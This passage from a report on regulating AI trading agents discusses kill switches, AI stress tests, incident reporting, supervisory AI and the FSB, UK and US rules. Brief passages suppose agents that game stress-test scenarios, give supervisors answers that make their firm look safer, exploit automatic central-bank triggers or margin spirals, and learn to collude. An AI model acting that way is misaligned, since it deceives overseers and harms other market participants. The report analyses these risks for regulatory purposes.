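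Stopping AI trading programs can make matters worse if it removes more buying than selling. Suppose traders want to sell 1,000 shares in the next second and buy 800. If the AI programs account for 700 of the sales and 600 of the purchases, stopping them cuts the excess of sales from 200 to 100. If they account for 500 of the sales and 600 of the purchases, stopping them raises the excess to 300. The authorities would have to work out within seconds which situation they were in. Firms whose programs had stopped could also be left with positions they could not hedge.

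The word "faulty" is also a problem, because an agent with a lawful exploit is doing what its owner trained it to do, and the owner could dispute any claim that it was malfunctioning. A rule based on the agent's effect on the market would avoid that argument, but it would need a reliable way to separate the agent's effect from everyone else's within seconds. Breeden presented the idea as a question for research and did not propose a trigger.

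### Stress tests with AI agents

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise UK financial policy, called for AI-specific stress tests. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the tests would prepare firms for market shocks caused by automated systems.

The Bank could adapt its system-wide exercises, in which firms say how they would respond to a shock, learn how others would respond and then reconsider. Firms could submit copies of their trading agents, and the Bank could run them together in one simulated market through thousands of scenarios, including some in which many agents sell at once. The Bank might then find a problem that no firm could see from its own tests.

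Firms would be reluctant to hand over their most valuable strategies, even to a central bank. A copy would also go out of date when the firm retrained its agent. If the same scenarios came up every year, developers might train agents to do well in them, with little effect on how the agents behaved elsewhere. The simulated market would also leave out traders beyond the Bank's reach, who may be the least cautious.

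### Incident reports and supervisors' own AI

Financial firms in the EU must already report major technology incidents, with a first notice due within 24 hours of discovery. The rules cover failures and attacks that compromise a firm's systems. An agent that profits from a margin spiral does not compromise any systems, so its owner would probably not have to file a report.

A wider reporting duty could cover any case where a firm's agent moved a market in a way the firm did not expect. This would help supervisors connect similar events at different firms. But a firm may not know that its agent caused the move, and its report could be used against it. A firm that has explained in writing how its agent makes money from forced sales can hardly claim that nobody there understood the strategy. American aviation has addressed a similar conflict since the 1970s by offering pilots limited protection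 from penalties if they promptly report unintentional violations. Market regulators could offer the same protection to firms that report a strategy and stop using it.

Danielsson and Uthemann want supervisors to go further and build AI systems that communicate directly with firms' AI systems. In the margin-call example, a supervisor's system could query each lender's system for the number of shares its customers would have to sell if the price fell 2%. The total would be 2,200 forced sales, with only 1,000 bids at the next price. No single lender could see this total, but the supervisor could use it to ask lenders to raise margin requirements gradually before any forced sales began.

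Breeden has described a related idea, a "digital twin" of the financial system that would simulate how its participants interact. AI could feed it many kinds of data and suggest how current conditions might go wrong. Both ideas depend on the quality of the firms' answers. A firm's system might be wrong about how it would behave in a panic, or might give answers that made the firm look safer. A direct link would also be an attractive target for hackers. The supervisor's system could share the firms' blind spots if it used the same underlying model.

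Danielsson and Uthemann also suggest that central banks set up support that starts automatically under set market conditions, because a committee would be too slow. This would help in a fast crisis but create a new rule to exploit. If a central bank promised to buy a bond after any 5% fall, an agent could buy the bond as the fall approached 5%, sell a few to push the price past the threshold, and sell the rest as the central bank's purchases raised the price. The central bank could make the trigger less predictable, but investors would then be less confident that help would arrive.

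### What authorities had adopted by December 2026

The FSB published the final version of its sound practices on 15 October 2026. Four of the 12 practices concern the whole organisation and cover strategy, accountability, risk management and the ability to adapt. The other eight concern particular AI systems and cover risk assessment, choice of technology, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cyber security and outside suppliers. According to DIGIT, the FSB added material on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers after consulting the industry.

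The practices are voluntary, and the FSB says they are not an international standard. The June draft recommended several measures that would help with trading agents: limits on what agents can do, kill switches, records of their intermediate steps, and tests before and after launch of how they interact with other agents. But its usual measures of performance were accuracy, the range of outputs, robustness, stability and the response to extreme inputs, and a profitable exploit could score well on all five. The FSB found little evidence that firms were using generative AI for fully autonomous trading, though some were exploring agents that carry out a sequence of trading tasks.

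The UK Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, calls for stress tests. It also calls for the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and on how well senior managers must understand their AI systems. By the same deadline, the committee wanted the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud companies as critical suppliers, which would bring their services to financial firms under direct oversight. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises the replies from the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA, which the committee published on 16 April.

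The Bank agreed that stress testing was valuable but did not promise a separate test of firms' trading agents. Breeden listed scenario analysis of AI's effects on the economy and asset prices, AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests, and simulations of herding, the subject of Project Logos. Only the simulations deal directly with how agents trade. The Financial Policy Committee had also asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on agents in payments and financial markets. When Breeden wrote, the Treasury had not designated any critical suppliers.

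American regulators have mostly relied on existing rules. In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on predictive data analytics, which would have applied when brokers and investment advisers used technology to predict or guide investors' behaviour. Firms would have had to eliminate or neutralise any conflict that put their interests ahead of investors'. The industry objected that the proposal covered too many ordinary tools, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025 along with 13 other proposals. The rule dealt with how firms treat their customers, so it would have done little about an agent that trades a firm's own money.

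In 2020 the CFTC abandoned a proposal that would have given it easier access to trading firms' source code, and instead adopted principles that require futures exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruption from electronic trading. In a December 2024 advisory, its staff reminded firms that existing duties apply when they use AI. No US statute appears to deal specifically with trading agents.

International supervisors have issued guidance for firms and for each other. IOSCO, the global association of securities regulators, published an AI toolkit for supervisors in May 2026. None of these measures requires a firm to test whether its agent profits from destabilising a market, although RTS 6 in the EU and UK does require firms to test any trading algorithm for disorderly trading.

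### Whether existing rules are enough

The financial industry generally prefers rules that apply equally to all technologies. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large financial firms, supported a principles-based and technology-neutral approach in its response to the FSB's draft. It warned authorities against turning the FSB's practices and case studies into detailed requirements.

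One good reason for this view is that market abuse law, pre-trade limits and testing duties already apply to trading programs, whether or not they use AI. Hall points out that managers are responsible for what their algorithms do, including any difference that results from choosing a complex model over a simpler one. Another reason is that rules for particular kinds of AI can go out of date quickly. A rule on generative AI would not have covered Mizuta's genetic algorithm or the Q-learning programs that learned to collude, and a firm could avoid a narrow definition by redesigning its model.

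Low adoption is another reason for regulators to wait. The Bank concluded in April 2026 that firms were not yet using advanced AI in a way that threatened the financial system, although it expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly. Regulators who wrote detailed rules now would be guessing how firms will eventually use trading agents.

Breeden was less confident by June. She said authorities must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules are sufficient, because the rules were not designed for autonomous agents. She also said that having a person approve every action is probably unrealistic. Managers can also meet every testing requirement and still miss a new exploit.

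Existing rules are probably adequate for trading errors and familiar kinds of manipulation, if firms and supervisors apply them properly. They are weaker where liability depends on intent, because a trade's legality can then depend on whether a person planned it or an agent learned it. Legislators could close that gap without a special law for AI by basing liability on a trade's effects, though honest sellers would then face more legal risk too.
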